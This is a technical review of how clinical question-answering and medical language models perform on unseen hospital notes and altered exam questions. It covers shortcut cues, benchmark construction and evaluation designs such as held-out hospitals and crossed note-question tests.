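Tests built by different people are hard to compare because the choice of reference answers can greatly change the same system's score. Three studies trained models on emrQA, the template-based question set, and tested them on MIMIC-III notes. Their results range from a small drop in performance to near-total failure.

| | 50-question test (2020) | CliniQG4QA | CLIFT |
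|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 1,287 | 7,500 |
| Who or what wrote them | Medical experts | Mostly software trained on emrQA | Software filling in templates, mostly emrQA's |
| Clinical text | New MIMIC-III notes | 36 discharge summaries | Pieces of notes, about 220 tokens each |
| emrQA subset used for training | Relation | Relation | Medication and Relation |
| ClinicalBERT's F1 on emrQA | 93.1 | Not reported | 87.0 |
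| ClinicalBERT's F1 on MIMIC-III | 60.2 | 79.6 | 14.2 to 36.9 |

All three tests used ClinicalBERT or, in CLIFT's case, its close relative BioClinicalBERT, so the choice of model can't explain the differences. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023), a review of the field, discusses the first two tests together as evidence of how models perform on unseen data, although ClinicalBERT's scores on them are nearly 20 points apart.

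None of the three tests uses notes from a completely new hospital, since some of the Relation subset's source notes came from Beth Israel, as did those in MIMIC-III.

### The 50-question test

Yue and colleagues had medical experts write 50 questions about MIMIC-III notes and mark the answers. Twelve used an emrQA template with a medical term absent from the training set, such as "How was the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis made?". Another 21 reworded a template. For example, "Was an edema found in the physical exam?" is a paraphrase of "Does he have any evidence of |problem| in |test|?". The other 17 were about things no template covers, such as which chemotherapy drugs the patient was receiving.

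| | Questions | DocReader, EM | DocReader, F1 | ClinicalBERT, EM | ClinicalBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA Relation test set | 181,464 | 86.94 | 94.85 | 85.33 | 93.06 |
| Known templates | 12 | 58.33 | 71.62 | 58.33 | 73.12 |
| Paraphrases | 21 | 38.09 | 57.28 | 38.09 | 62.04 |
| New questions | 17 | 29.41 | 35.35 | 23.53 | 48.79 |
| All 50 | 50 | 40.00 | 53.27 | 38.00 | 60.19 |

The percentages look more precise than they are. An exact match of 58.33 means 7 right out of 12, and one more right answer would have made it 66.67. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If DocReader had kept its 87% success rate, it would have scored 7 or fewer out of 12 only about once in 75 tries.

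The experts' choice of answer boundaries also cannot explain most of the drop in scores on new questions. DocReader matched the reference exactly on five of the 17. Its F1 over the whole group implies that its other 12 answers had an average F1 of only 8, so most of them shared few or no words with the reference and came from the wrong part of the note. ClinicalBERT matched exactly on four, but its inexact answers had an average F1 of 33, so they were more often near the right place.

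Yue and colleagues suggest that ClinicalBERT did better because it was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. The other two tests give this idea little support. On CliniQG4QA, ClinicalBERT scored 79.6 and DocReader 80.0, and on CLIFT, a model related to ClinicalBERT ranked around the middle of twelve. Pretraining on a hospital's notes evidently doesn't guarantee good answers to questions about them.

### Whether the drop was 20% or 30%

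Yue and colleagues reported a drop of roughly 20% on the known templates. Later papers from the same group put it at around 30%, including Yue and colleagues in the CliniQG4QA paper and Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*. Both figures describe the same 12 questions, and the difference is probably one of measure:

| Loss on known templates, in points | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|
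| DocReader | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| ClinicalBERT | 19.9 | 27.0 |

The 20% figure fits the drop in F1, and the 30% figure fits the drop in exact match. This is an inference, because the later papers don't name the measure, but no other reading of the published scores produces both numbers so easily. Both figures are losses in percentage points. As a share of its original scores, DocReader lost 24% of its F1 and 33% of its exact match.

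The losses of 40% on paraphrases and 60% on new questions given in the original paper are for DocReader. ClinicalBERT lost 31 points on paraphrases and 44 on new questions.

A more serious problem is that the CliniQG4QA paper attributes the 30% drop only to differences in the notes' topics, structure and style. The medical terms in the questions also changed, and people marked the answers, whereas emrQA's software had copied out whole lines. On Relation questions, experts' answers had usually matched the software's, so the change of method may not have mattered much. But that comparison used i2b2 notes, and nobody has repeated it on MIMIC-III.

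### Why the loss on CliniQG4QA was mild

Zhang, who helped build CliniQG4QA, describes the 2020 test set as too small and not publicly available. The new test set is public and has about 36 questions for each of its 36 notes. The team made sure that none of the notes were also in emrQA.

These are the scores of models trained on emrQA's Relation subset:

| | Questions | DocReader, EM | DocReader, F1 | ClinicalBERT, EM | ClinicalBERT, F1 |
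|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by software, kept by experts | 975 | 61.44 | 78.82 | 61.23 | 78.56 |
| Written by experts | 312 | 69.87 | 83.66 | 69.23 | 82.83 |
| All | 1,287 | 63.48 | 79.99 | 63.17 | 79.59 |

The paper gives no emrQA score for these models, so the comparison here is with DocReader's emrQA score in the 2020 paper. The loss is about 15 points of F1 and 23 points of exact match.

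None of the three papers tested why its result differs from the others, so any explanation is an inference from how each team built its test. For CliniQG4QA, the most important reason is probably the mix of questions. If the samples that Lehman and colleagues checked are typical, about 86% of its questions are filled-in emrQA templates, compared with 24% of those in the 2020 test.

The fair comparison is therefore with the 12 known-template questions. DocReader's exact match was 58.3 on those and 63.5 on CliniQG4QA, a difference of less than one question in 12. The F1 gap is 8 points, also small for a group of 12. So the two tests' results differ much less than their overall scores suggest.

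The first words of the questions support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Questions starting with "Does", "Has" or "Is" make up 77% of emrQA. They make up 56% of CliniQG4QA, according to the counts on its dataset page, *Annotated Question-Answer Pairs for Clinical Notes in the MIMIC-III Database* (Yue, Zhang and Sun, 2021). Questions starting with "How", "Why" or "When" make up 2% of emrQA and 8% of CliniQG4QA. "Does the patient have any pain?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but a line that mentions pain will often suffice as the answer.

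One result suggests that question wording hardly matters on this test. The team also trained DocReader on software-generated questions about other MIMIC-III notes. When run on emrQA, this software began 96% of its questions with "Does" and produced no "how" or "why" questions. DocReader still reached an F1 of 79.4, almost the same as when it was trained on emrQA's more varied questions. Training on MIMIC-III notes probably made up for some of the generated questions' lack of variety.

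Another possible cause is that the annotators, who were medical graduate students, saw questions written by nine models and could keep any that sounded natural and matched their answers. This filter would remove confusing questions, but the remaining ones would still resemble emrQA's.

But the models did worse on the questions that software wrote than on the experts' own, by 5 points of F1 and 8 of exact match for DocReader, which suggests that the resemblance was not the main reason for the high scores. Yue and colleagues think the experts' questions were more readable and sensible. Perhaps the students also wrote questions about sentences whose meaning was plain. Neither explanation has been tested, and the students had seen the software's pairs before writing their own questions, so those questions are not a clean comparison group.

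The reference answers also give an advantage to emrQA-trained models. Before writing a question, the software selected a passage of the note to ask about, and it had learned from emrQA's answers how long that passage should be. In the example on the dataset's page, the answer to "Why did the patient get abd pain?" is "5. abd pain: suspect secondary to chronic pancreatitis", which includes the list number.

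DocReader, trained on emrQA, answered this question with "5. abd pain". This only repeats what the questioner already knew, but its F1 is 55 out of 100 because all three of its words are among the reference's eight. An F1 of 80 on this kind of test may therefore include a good deal of credit for useless answers, so exact match is the safer measure.

A model that learned a different answer convention did much worse. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Question Answering with Masked Self-training* (2022), a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, trained only on *SQuAD*'s Wikipedia questions, had an exact match of 14.6 and an F1 of 47.8 on clinical questions from this dataset. On four non-clinical datasets, the same model had exact matches of 41 to 50 and F1 scores of 57 to 66, so exact match fell much further than F1. A model that marked only the three key words of a ten-word line would have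 an F1 of 46 and an exact match of 0, which is about the pattern here. The paper attributes the low scores to the differences between Wikipedia and clinical notes, and to noise in the data. Both probably contributed, but the different answer convention better explains why exact match fell so much more.

### Why the loss on CLIFT was severe

Pal trained twelve BERT-type models on emrQA, where they scored between 85.7 and 91.7, and tested them on five sets of questions:

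| Test set | Questions | Average answer, in tokens | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Mean F1 of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 2,000 | 4.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 | 39.6 |
| Cancer | 1,500 | 4.1 | 25.5 | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Heart disease | 1,500 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Medication | 1,500 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| Obesity | 1,000 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Pal's text gives the losses as 44 to 73 points, but the upper end should be 77, the loss for the PubMedBERT model on the obesity questions.

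These scores are far below even the 2020 test's result for paraphrases, although most of the questions came from emrQA's own templates. The texts were also about a quarter as long as emrQA's notes, which should have made the answers easier to find. When Yue and colleagues shortened emrQA's notes in a similar way, scores rose slightly.

Unfamiliar templates may explain part of the loss. Pal trained the models on emrQA's Medication and Relation subsets, but emrQA has separate subsets for smoking, obesity and heart disease. If CLIFT's questions on these subjects used templates from those subsets, the models had never seen those templates. But the ranking of subjects doesn't fit this explanation well. The models did best on smoking and second best on cancer, for which emrQA has no subset. On medication, which they had trained on heavily, they averaged 20.6.

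Answer length is a better candidate. The models had learned to return whole lines, about ten tokens long, and CLIFT's reference answers average about four. If a model returns the correct ten-token line and the reference is four tokens within it, precision is 0.4 and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57.

A model that found the right line every time would thus score about 57, about 30 points below its emrQA score. If it found the right line 80% of the time, it would score about 46, close to the best result on smoking. Shorter answers lower the score further. Returning a ten-word line when the answer is a one-word dose gives an F1 of 0.18, which could be one reason for the poor medication scores.

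This is an inference, since Pal doesn't report how long the models' answers were. One comparison among the twelve modestly supports it. Two versions of RoBERTa had nearly the same emrQA score, about 90, but the one that had earlier trained on *SQuAD*, where answers tend to be short, averaged 30.7 over CLIFT's five sets, while the other averaged 25.5. The three models with the highest averages had all trained on *SQuAD* first. CLIFT's items include a passage of evidence as well as an answer, so someone could check the inference fairly easily by scoring the models' outputs against the evidence instead.

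Even so, answer length can't fully explain the results. A mean of 14.9 on obesity would imply that the models found the right line only about a quarter of the time, far less often than on the other two tests.

Pal also put CLIFT's notes in lower case, removed the punctuation and wrote out some abbreviations, such as "y.o.", whereas emrQA's notes still have the capitals and colons that mark headings and the full stops between sentences. Removing punctuation could even change the facts, if "2.5 mg" became "25 mg". Losing capitals probably did little harm, because the *SQuAD*-trained RoBERTa is case-sensitive and was still the best model on three of the five sets. Losing punctuation may have mattered more to models that had learned to start and stop their answers at the ends of lines. Pal didn't test the models on the unaltered text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

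### Causes that probably explain little

Discarding questions probably did not cause CLIFT's low scores. Pal generated about 25,000 question–answer pairs and discarded 15,000 as noisy or wrong, and a further check left 7,500. Removing bad pairs should raise scores, if it changes them at all, unless the reviewers happened to prefer hard questions. In CliniQG4QA, the students chose which questions generated by software to keep, and their selection may well have helped the models.

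The training data differed too. The answers in the Medication subset are often broken sentences, and models trained on them might start or end their own answers in the wrong place. But the CLIFT models had evidently learned emrQA about as well as others. ClinicalBERT's scores on the two subsets in the 2020 paper would average 88 on a combined test set, and a related model in CLIFT scored 87. The 2020 test and CliniQG4QA both used 5% samples of the Relation training questions, so training data can't explain much of the gap between those two.

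Sample size matters for the 2020 test, where the three groups have 12, 21 and 17 questions. It can't explain the gap between the CliniQG4QA and CLIFT scores. Both have over a thousand questions, and the difference between 80 and 15 is too large to be due to chance, even though answers to questions about the same note tend to be right or wrong together.

### What the 50 questions could not separate

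The 2020 test comes closest to separating the effect of new notes from that of new questions. On the known templates, DocReader lost 23 points, mostly because of the new notes if one ignores the new terms and the hand-marked answers. It lost another 14 points when the questions were paraphrased, or another 36 when they were entirely new. ClinicalBERT's corresponding losses were 20, 11 and 24 points.

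However, the experts asked all these questions about new notes. Of the four combinations of old and new questions and notes, the test lacks only new questions on old notes. A question about chemotherapy drugs might be just as hard on an i2b2 note, because no emrQA template asks for such a list. Or the models might be able to answer an unfamiliar question on a familiar kind of note, and fail only when both change. The 36 points are consistent with either explanation. A crossed design, with all four combinations, could distinguish between them.

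An earlier experiment provides some of the missing evidence on paraphrases. Rawat, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering*, trained and tested models only on i2b2 notes, using different notes for each. For each kind of request, they used about 70% of emrQA's templates for training and the rest for testing, so the test questions made familiar requests in new wording. ClinicalBERT had an F1 of 74.8 on these questions, compared with 82.3 when it was trained on all the templates.

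New wording therefore lowered performance by about 7.6 points when the source of the notes was held fixed. This is the only cause discussed here that an experiment has isolated. The second model also had 50% more training examples, but that probably made little difference because extra emrQA questions are mostly redundant.

The loss is smaller than the 11 to 14 points in the 2020 test. That test had so few questions that the two results may not differ, but a smaller loss would also be expected here because Rawat and colleagues gave the model only the sentence that contained the answer. The model had to choose which words to mark but could not pick the wrong sentence. In a whole note, unfamiliar wording could make it worse at both finding the sentence and marking the words.

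## Shortcuts: cues that work only in the source data

A model can answer many emrQA questions by matching words between the question and the note. This word overlap is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the source data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

A shortcut is a particular model's learned reliance on a cue, whereas dataset shift is a change in the data. The shortcut does no harm while the cue keeps predicting the answer, so an ordinary test on source data does not reveal it. A shift exposes the shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the answer in the new data.

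### A writer's style as a cue

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe how a doctor's writing style could become a shortcut. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular doctors, and each doctor writes differently, so a model trained to detect a condition may learn to recognise the doctor's style instead.

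Suppose the heart failure specialists at hospital A write in fragments, while most of their colleagues write full sentences. At hospital B, writing style is unrelated to the diagnosis. Each hospital has 1,000 notes, half of them about patients with heart failure.

| | A: heart failure | A: no heart failure | B: heart failure | B: no heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped notes | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
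| Full sentences | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

A rule that diagnoses heart failure from clipped writing is right on 900 of 1,000 notes at hospital A, an accuracy of 90%. At hospital B it is right on 500 of 1,000, or 50%, which is no better than chance. At a hospital where A's pattern was reversed, its accuracy would be 10%.

Now suppose another rule looks for medical evidence, such as swollen ankles, and is right 85% of the time at every hospital, whatever the style of the note. Anyone who compared the two rules at hospital A would choose the one based on style. Combining them wouldn't help. At hospital A, the style rule is right and the medical rule wrong in 13.5% of notes, while the reverse is true in 8.5%. A model that had only these two cues and made as few errors as possible would therefore ignore the medical evidence, even with no fault in its training. Real notes contain many more cues,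 so a real model would probably use a mixture.

In the formal version by Feder and colleagues, hospitals differ only in how often each writer sees each diagnosis. They show that the best classifier for data where writer and diagnosis are unrelated is equally accurate at all such hospitals, and that no other classifier has higher worst-case accuracy across them. In the example, this classifier is the rule with 85% accuracy.

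Weighting the notes differently in training could approximate such data at hospital A. Each of the 900 typical notes would count as 0.56 of a note, and each of the 100 atypical ones as five. Style would then no longer predict the diagnosis, but the 100 atypical notes would make up half the total weight.

### Adding notes in another doctor's style

Counterfactual augmentation avoids this dependence on a few notes by adding versions of each note as other doctors might have written it, with the diagnosis unchanged. For MIMIC-III, Feder and colleagues estimated these versions from pairs of patients with similar drugs and laboratory results. In each pair, the same person wrote both patients' last progress notes, but different people wrote their discharge summaries. They took the change from progress note to discharge summary in one patient and applied it to the other patient's progress note. In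 the main experiment, they did this with numerical representations of the notes, so no one had to read or write the new versions.

They then trained a BERT-type model to find medical conditions and tested it on the 2010 i2b2 notes. The augmentation raised precision there by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, but did not improve either on MIMIC-III itself. Weakening a shortcut should produce this pattern, because the cue still works on the source data. Simply asking a language model to write more examples helped slightly on MIMIC-III, but on i2b2 it helped less than any of the methods designed for new settings.

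The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't measure how much the original model had relied on style. Also, some of the i2b2 writers may not have been new to the model, since the two sets of notes share a hospital.

In a separate experiment, Feder and colleagues created a known shortcut by selecting restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating. An ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.85 on the original reviews and 0.64 on this version. Adding rewritten reviews raised accuracy to 0.75, recovering about half of the loss, while weighting the reviews raised it to 0.68.

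*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the results of rewriting examples as mixed outside the source data. It argues that the gains level off because the rewritten examples repeat the same few kinds of change, much as emrQA's extra questions repeat the same templates. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that people or programs that rewrite examples to remove one cue may introduce another.

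### The hospital as a cue in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a clearer experiment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network could identify the hospital system a chest X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. This helped predict pneumonia because the disease was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

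Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible by building training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the rate was equal at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

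Patient records can also reveal which hospital they came from. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) could predict a record's hospital 72–78% of the time from what ordinary models had learned about the record. The study used whole records rather than notes alone.

### Hiding half of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each example. If it does much better than guessing, the visible part must contain cues to the answer.

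Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, tested whether a classifier could label statements about patients without seeing the clinical notes they were based on. To create the dataset, doctors read a passage from the medical history in a MIMIC-III note and wrote three statements about the patient: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A system is normally given the passage and one statement, and must decide which kind of statement it is. A simple word-based classifier that saw only the statements labelled 62.6% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, even though a statement such as "The patient has diabetes" should give no clue to its label without the passage.

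The doctors' writing habits made the answers easier to guess. For a false statement about a patient in intensive care, they often wrote that the patient was well, with phrases such as "normal breathing" or "no history of cancer". Of the examples that fitted this pattern, 83.8% were false statements. For a possibly true statement, they often supplied a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient with an altered mental state (57.8%). For a true one, they might replace a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic" (45.2%). The classifier accordingly found 73% of the false statements but only 54% of the true ones.

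*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced MedNLI, also reports the problem. A similar classifier scored 61.9 on MedNLI, compared with 67.0 on SNLI and 53.9 on MultiNLI, two general-language datasets written by online workers. The medical training of MedNLI's writers evidently didn't prevent such habits.

The same paper suggests using these systems to check patients' notes against the entry criteria of clinical trials. A model that relied on the shortcut could do badly at this, because notes contain many true statements, such as "normal creatinine", that it would tend to label false.

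A partial-input baseline shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a stronger model that is also given the passage may not use it. When Herlihy and Rudinger also gave their simple classifier the passage, its score fell to 0.51, presumably because it couldn't compare the two texts and the extra words only added noise.

They also used a set of simple classifiers to separate the examples into easy and difficult ones, counting an example as difficult if the classifiers couldn't reliably label it. The statement-only classifier scored 0.65 on the easy test examples and 0.40 on the difficult ones, but part of this gap results from how the examples were separated. The division is more useful for testing other models, because a model that does well only on the easy examples is probably relying on the same cues.

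### Replacing a term with another name for it

Substitution tests change the wording of a question but not its meaning. Yue and colleagues applied one to emrQA's Relation questions. A program found the medical terms in each question and replaced them with synonyms or abbreviations from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical vocabulary. This produced 125,338 altered test questions, and the training questions stayed the same.

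They then added medical knowledge to DocReader by pairing the usual numerical representation of each word with one for the medical concept behind it, learned from the relations in UMLS. Two names for the same drug could therefore share a representation even if they had no letters in common. This raised F1 on the altered questions by about 5 points.

Missing knowledge had apparently caused few errors on the original questions, so the gain suggests that knowledge matters more once word matching no longer works. But the 5-point gain is the benefit of the added knowledge, not the loss caused by the synonyms, so it isn't a measure of how much the model had depended on matching. A program chose the synonyms, so some of the new questions may also have been unnatural.

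Drug names allow a cleaner test, since a brand name and its generic name refer to the same medicine. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions, and doctors removed any questions that no longer made sense. Accuracy fell by an average of 4%. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, while commercial models generally lost less.

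Gallifant and colleagues tested whether the models could link brand names to drugs by asking them to match the names directly. The larger models were right more than 97% of the time, but they didn't always make the link when the name appeared in a longer question.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the exam questions. They found text from 99% of the test questions in MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, in a large public collection of training text. The figure was 34% for MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams. If memorised wording were the main cause, one might expect a larger drop on MedQA, but the drop was larger on MedMCQA. A model trained only on this public collection lost nothing on MedQA, but it had originally scored just 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A simpler explanation for the drops is that brand names are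 rarer than generic names in both training text and exam questions.

Generic names also contain a clue that many brand names lack. The World Health Organization standardises their endings to indicate drug class, so "-cillin" marks a type of antibiotic. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on invented names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". Although one of the options was "non-existent drug", the real ending consistently drew models towards the definition of the matching class. Nonsense words without a real ending, such as "dimiglimto", had much less effect, so the models were responding mainly to the ending rather than accepting any strange name.

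For real drugs, Mo and colleagues estimated how much of a model's answer came from the ending of the drug's name. Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The ending then accounts for (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference between the real name and nonsense. In *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the research institute Ai2 reports the results for its model, Olmo 3. The ending was the main source for 12–18% of drugs, and for another 51–59% the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge. The version tested was small, and larger models may have such knowledge of more drugs.

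The ending of a drug's name is only partly a shortcut. It reliably indicates the drug's class, but not facts that differ within the class. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending.

### Exam questions with the right option removed

Another kind of test changes the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In one question, it replaced "Reassurance". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each question and kept 68.

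All six models did worse on the altered versions, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates are rough because the test had only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true loss could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points.

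Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests reliance on familiar patterns. However, the altered question may be harder. A model can answer the original by seeing that reassurance is better than the other options, but to answer the new one it must be confident that every remaining option is wrong. The clinician checked that the new answer was correct, but not that the question was equally difficult.

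People find such questions harder too. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. This loss of about 20 points is well within the range of losses for the six models. Nobody gave Bedi and colleagues' 68 questions to doctors, so there is no human score to compare with the models'. *None of the Others* (2025), which describes the general technique, also calls for human comparisons.

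Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on questions from many subjects. Adding "none of the above" as a wrong option made little difference to scores, but making it the right answer lowered them by 30–50%, so the option's presence alone doesn't explain the drop. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer first and then check whether it is listed.

Training on the format recovered much of the lost accuracy. A small Llama model's accuracy on questions where "none of the above" was correct rose from 0.285 to 0.577, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (0.632 and 0.636). The model evidently contained much of the necessary knowledge before this training but seldom selected that option. However, its accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.547 when "none of the above" was a wrong option.

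These results fit the explanation in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) that models choose whichever option seems least wrong. This shortcut works on any exam where one option is always correct, but it fails when a doctor asks which of three drugs to give and the patient should have none of them. A model can use it without having memorised any question, and using it doesn't mean that the model can't reason about medicine.

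People are sensitive to wording too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect, and small changes to the wording often caused both to fail.

### Have newer models overcome the problem?

No study seems to have exactly repeated either the drug-name swap or Bedi and colleagues' test on models from 2026. In the closest study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions without replacing it, and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an answer 55–81% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 81%. An instruction to abstain unless highly confident reduced these two rates to 42% and 65%.

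The tests are too different to show a trend, although these figures look worse than those from 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested on both, got 16% of the altered questions wrong when "None of the other answers" was an option. It chose a wrong option on 78% when that option was absent and it had to abstain. The questions also differed, but the format probably explains most of a gap this large.

Some of the answers that Handler and colleagues counted as failures may also have been reasonable. In the 2025 study, the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, but Handler and colleagues describe no such check. If 32% of their questions still had an acceptable option and the models always chose it, the failure rate on the remaining questions would still be substantial, at between 34% and 72%.

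In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed all the answer options and asked models to write the answers themselves. Across twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and a human expert agreed with it in 49 of 50 checks, so grading errors probably explain little of the drop.

But much of it could occur without any shortcut. A model that knew the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%. If it could also rule out two wrong options for each guess, it would score about 75%. Some questions may also become ambiguous without their options, since "Which of the following is a cause of chest pain?" has many correct answers.

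To test for memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model managed this for 26.8% of questions and the weakest for 9.3%. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memory caused all this difference, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The test can miss memorised questions, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

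## Measuring performance on unseen notes and questions

Random train-test splits seldom reveal when a system relies on shortcuts. To test how it handles new data, developers must exclude a whole group of examples from training, such as all the notes from one hospital.

### What to hold out

The choice of group determines what the score can show.

| Group kept out of training | What the score estimates | What usually stays the same |
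|---|---|---|
| Some patients | Performance on new patients | Hospital, writers, kinds of question |
| Some question templates | Performance on new wording | Notes and the facts requested |
| A specialty | Performance in another department | Hospital and record software |
| The most recent notes | Performance on the hospital's later notes | Hospital and most of the writers |
| A hospital | Performance at another hospital | Task definition, sometimes the annotators |

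Splitting by patient is the minimum for clinical notes, since one patient's notes tend to repeat the same history. Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026), in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, did this for a system that writes reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They put 60% of each hospital's patients in the training set, 20% in a validation set for choosing settings, and 20% in the test set. In a split by time, the test notes must all be written later than the training notes. If developers pick test notes at random from ten years of records, the system will have trained on notes written later than some of its test notes.

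*MedSlice* (2025) trained a language model to divide notes into sections, using notes from a breast cancer centre. The internal test used notes from gastrointestinal and neurological cancer centres at the same institution. The external test kept the disease the same but changed the institution, using the best version of the model on 50 notes about breast cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. One annotator labelled all the external notes using the project's existing codebook, which limits answer shift. Neither test measured performance when the specialty and the institution changed together.

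In leave-one-hospital-out testing, developers train on notes from all but one hospital, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have left out each hospital once. The 2014 negation study did the same with its four corpora. F1 on the corpus left out averaged 75.5 and ranged from 69.1 to 83.9. For anyone with a fifth corpus, the spread matters more than the average. If the four scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth would run from about 50 to 100. More notes from the same four corpora would hardly narrow it.

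Leave-one-hospital-out testing produces a different model in each round, so it evaluates a method of training. External validation evaluates one finished model, with its prompt, preprocessing and decision threshold fixed before anyone looks at the target labels. A hospital about to install a system needs external validation of the version it will use.

### Crossing notes with questions

None of these splits can separate the effects of new notes and new questions when both change. A crossed design can, but the 50-question test supplied only three of the four test sets it needs. These are DocReader's F1 scores:

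| | Known question templates | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out notes from the source | 94.9 | not tested |
| MIMIC-III notes | 71.6 | 35.4 |

If new questions lowered DocReader's score as much on source notes as on MIMIC-III notes, the missing score would be about 59. A score near 95 would mean that new questions lower its score only on unfamiliar notes. A score near 35 would mean that DocReader does equally badly on new questions on both sets of notes.

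Let *a* and *b* be the scores on source notes with known and new questions, and *c* and *d* the corresponding scores on new notes. The interaction is

(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*),

which is zero if the two effects simply add up. For a fair comparison, the same people should write the new questions for both sets of notes, and one rule should govern the answers in all four test sets.

The design needs many questions, because the interaction combines the random errors of four scores. If a system gets about 60% of answers right in each test set, estimating the interaction to within 10 points takes roughly 370 independent questions per set. With 17 per set, the margin of error would be 47 points. No published clinical study seems to have used the full design.

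### Three parts of a measured drop

Some of the difference between two test scores may come from chance or from the way developers chose their model. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that separates these effects, and Pal adopted it for CLIFT.

Let *L*(*S*) be a system's average error on the source test set *S*, and *L*(*P*) the error it would have over the whole source distribution *P*. Let *L*(*T*) and *L*(*Q*) be the same for a target test set *T* and distribution *Q*. Adding and subtracting *L*(*P*) and *L*(*Q*) leaves the difference unchanged, so

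*L*(*S*) − *L*(*T*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*P*)] + [*L*(*P*) − *L*(*Q*)] + [*L*(*Q*) − *L*(*T*)].

The terms are called the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalisation gap. They are negative when the system does worse on the target, because *L* measures errors.

The adaptivity gap arises when developers use the test set to choose among models. Suppose 12 models make independent mistakes and would each get 40% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 50 questions, the luckiest model would score about 51%. If a developer reported that score, it would overstate the model's performance, which would average about 40% on new tests. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

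The distribution gap is the real effect of moving from *P* to *Q*. The generalisation gap, despite its name, comes only from which examples happened to be in the target test set, and it shrinks as the set grows.

Nobody can observe *L*(*P*) or *L*(*Q*) directly. Miller and colleagues estimated the adaptivity gap by building a new test set for *SQuAD* from other Wikipedia articles and giving question writers nearly the same instructions. Across more than 100 existing models, F1 on the new set differed from F1 on the original by 1.5 points on average. If developers had been fitting their models to the original test, the best models' scores would have levelled off on the new one, but they did not.

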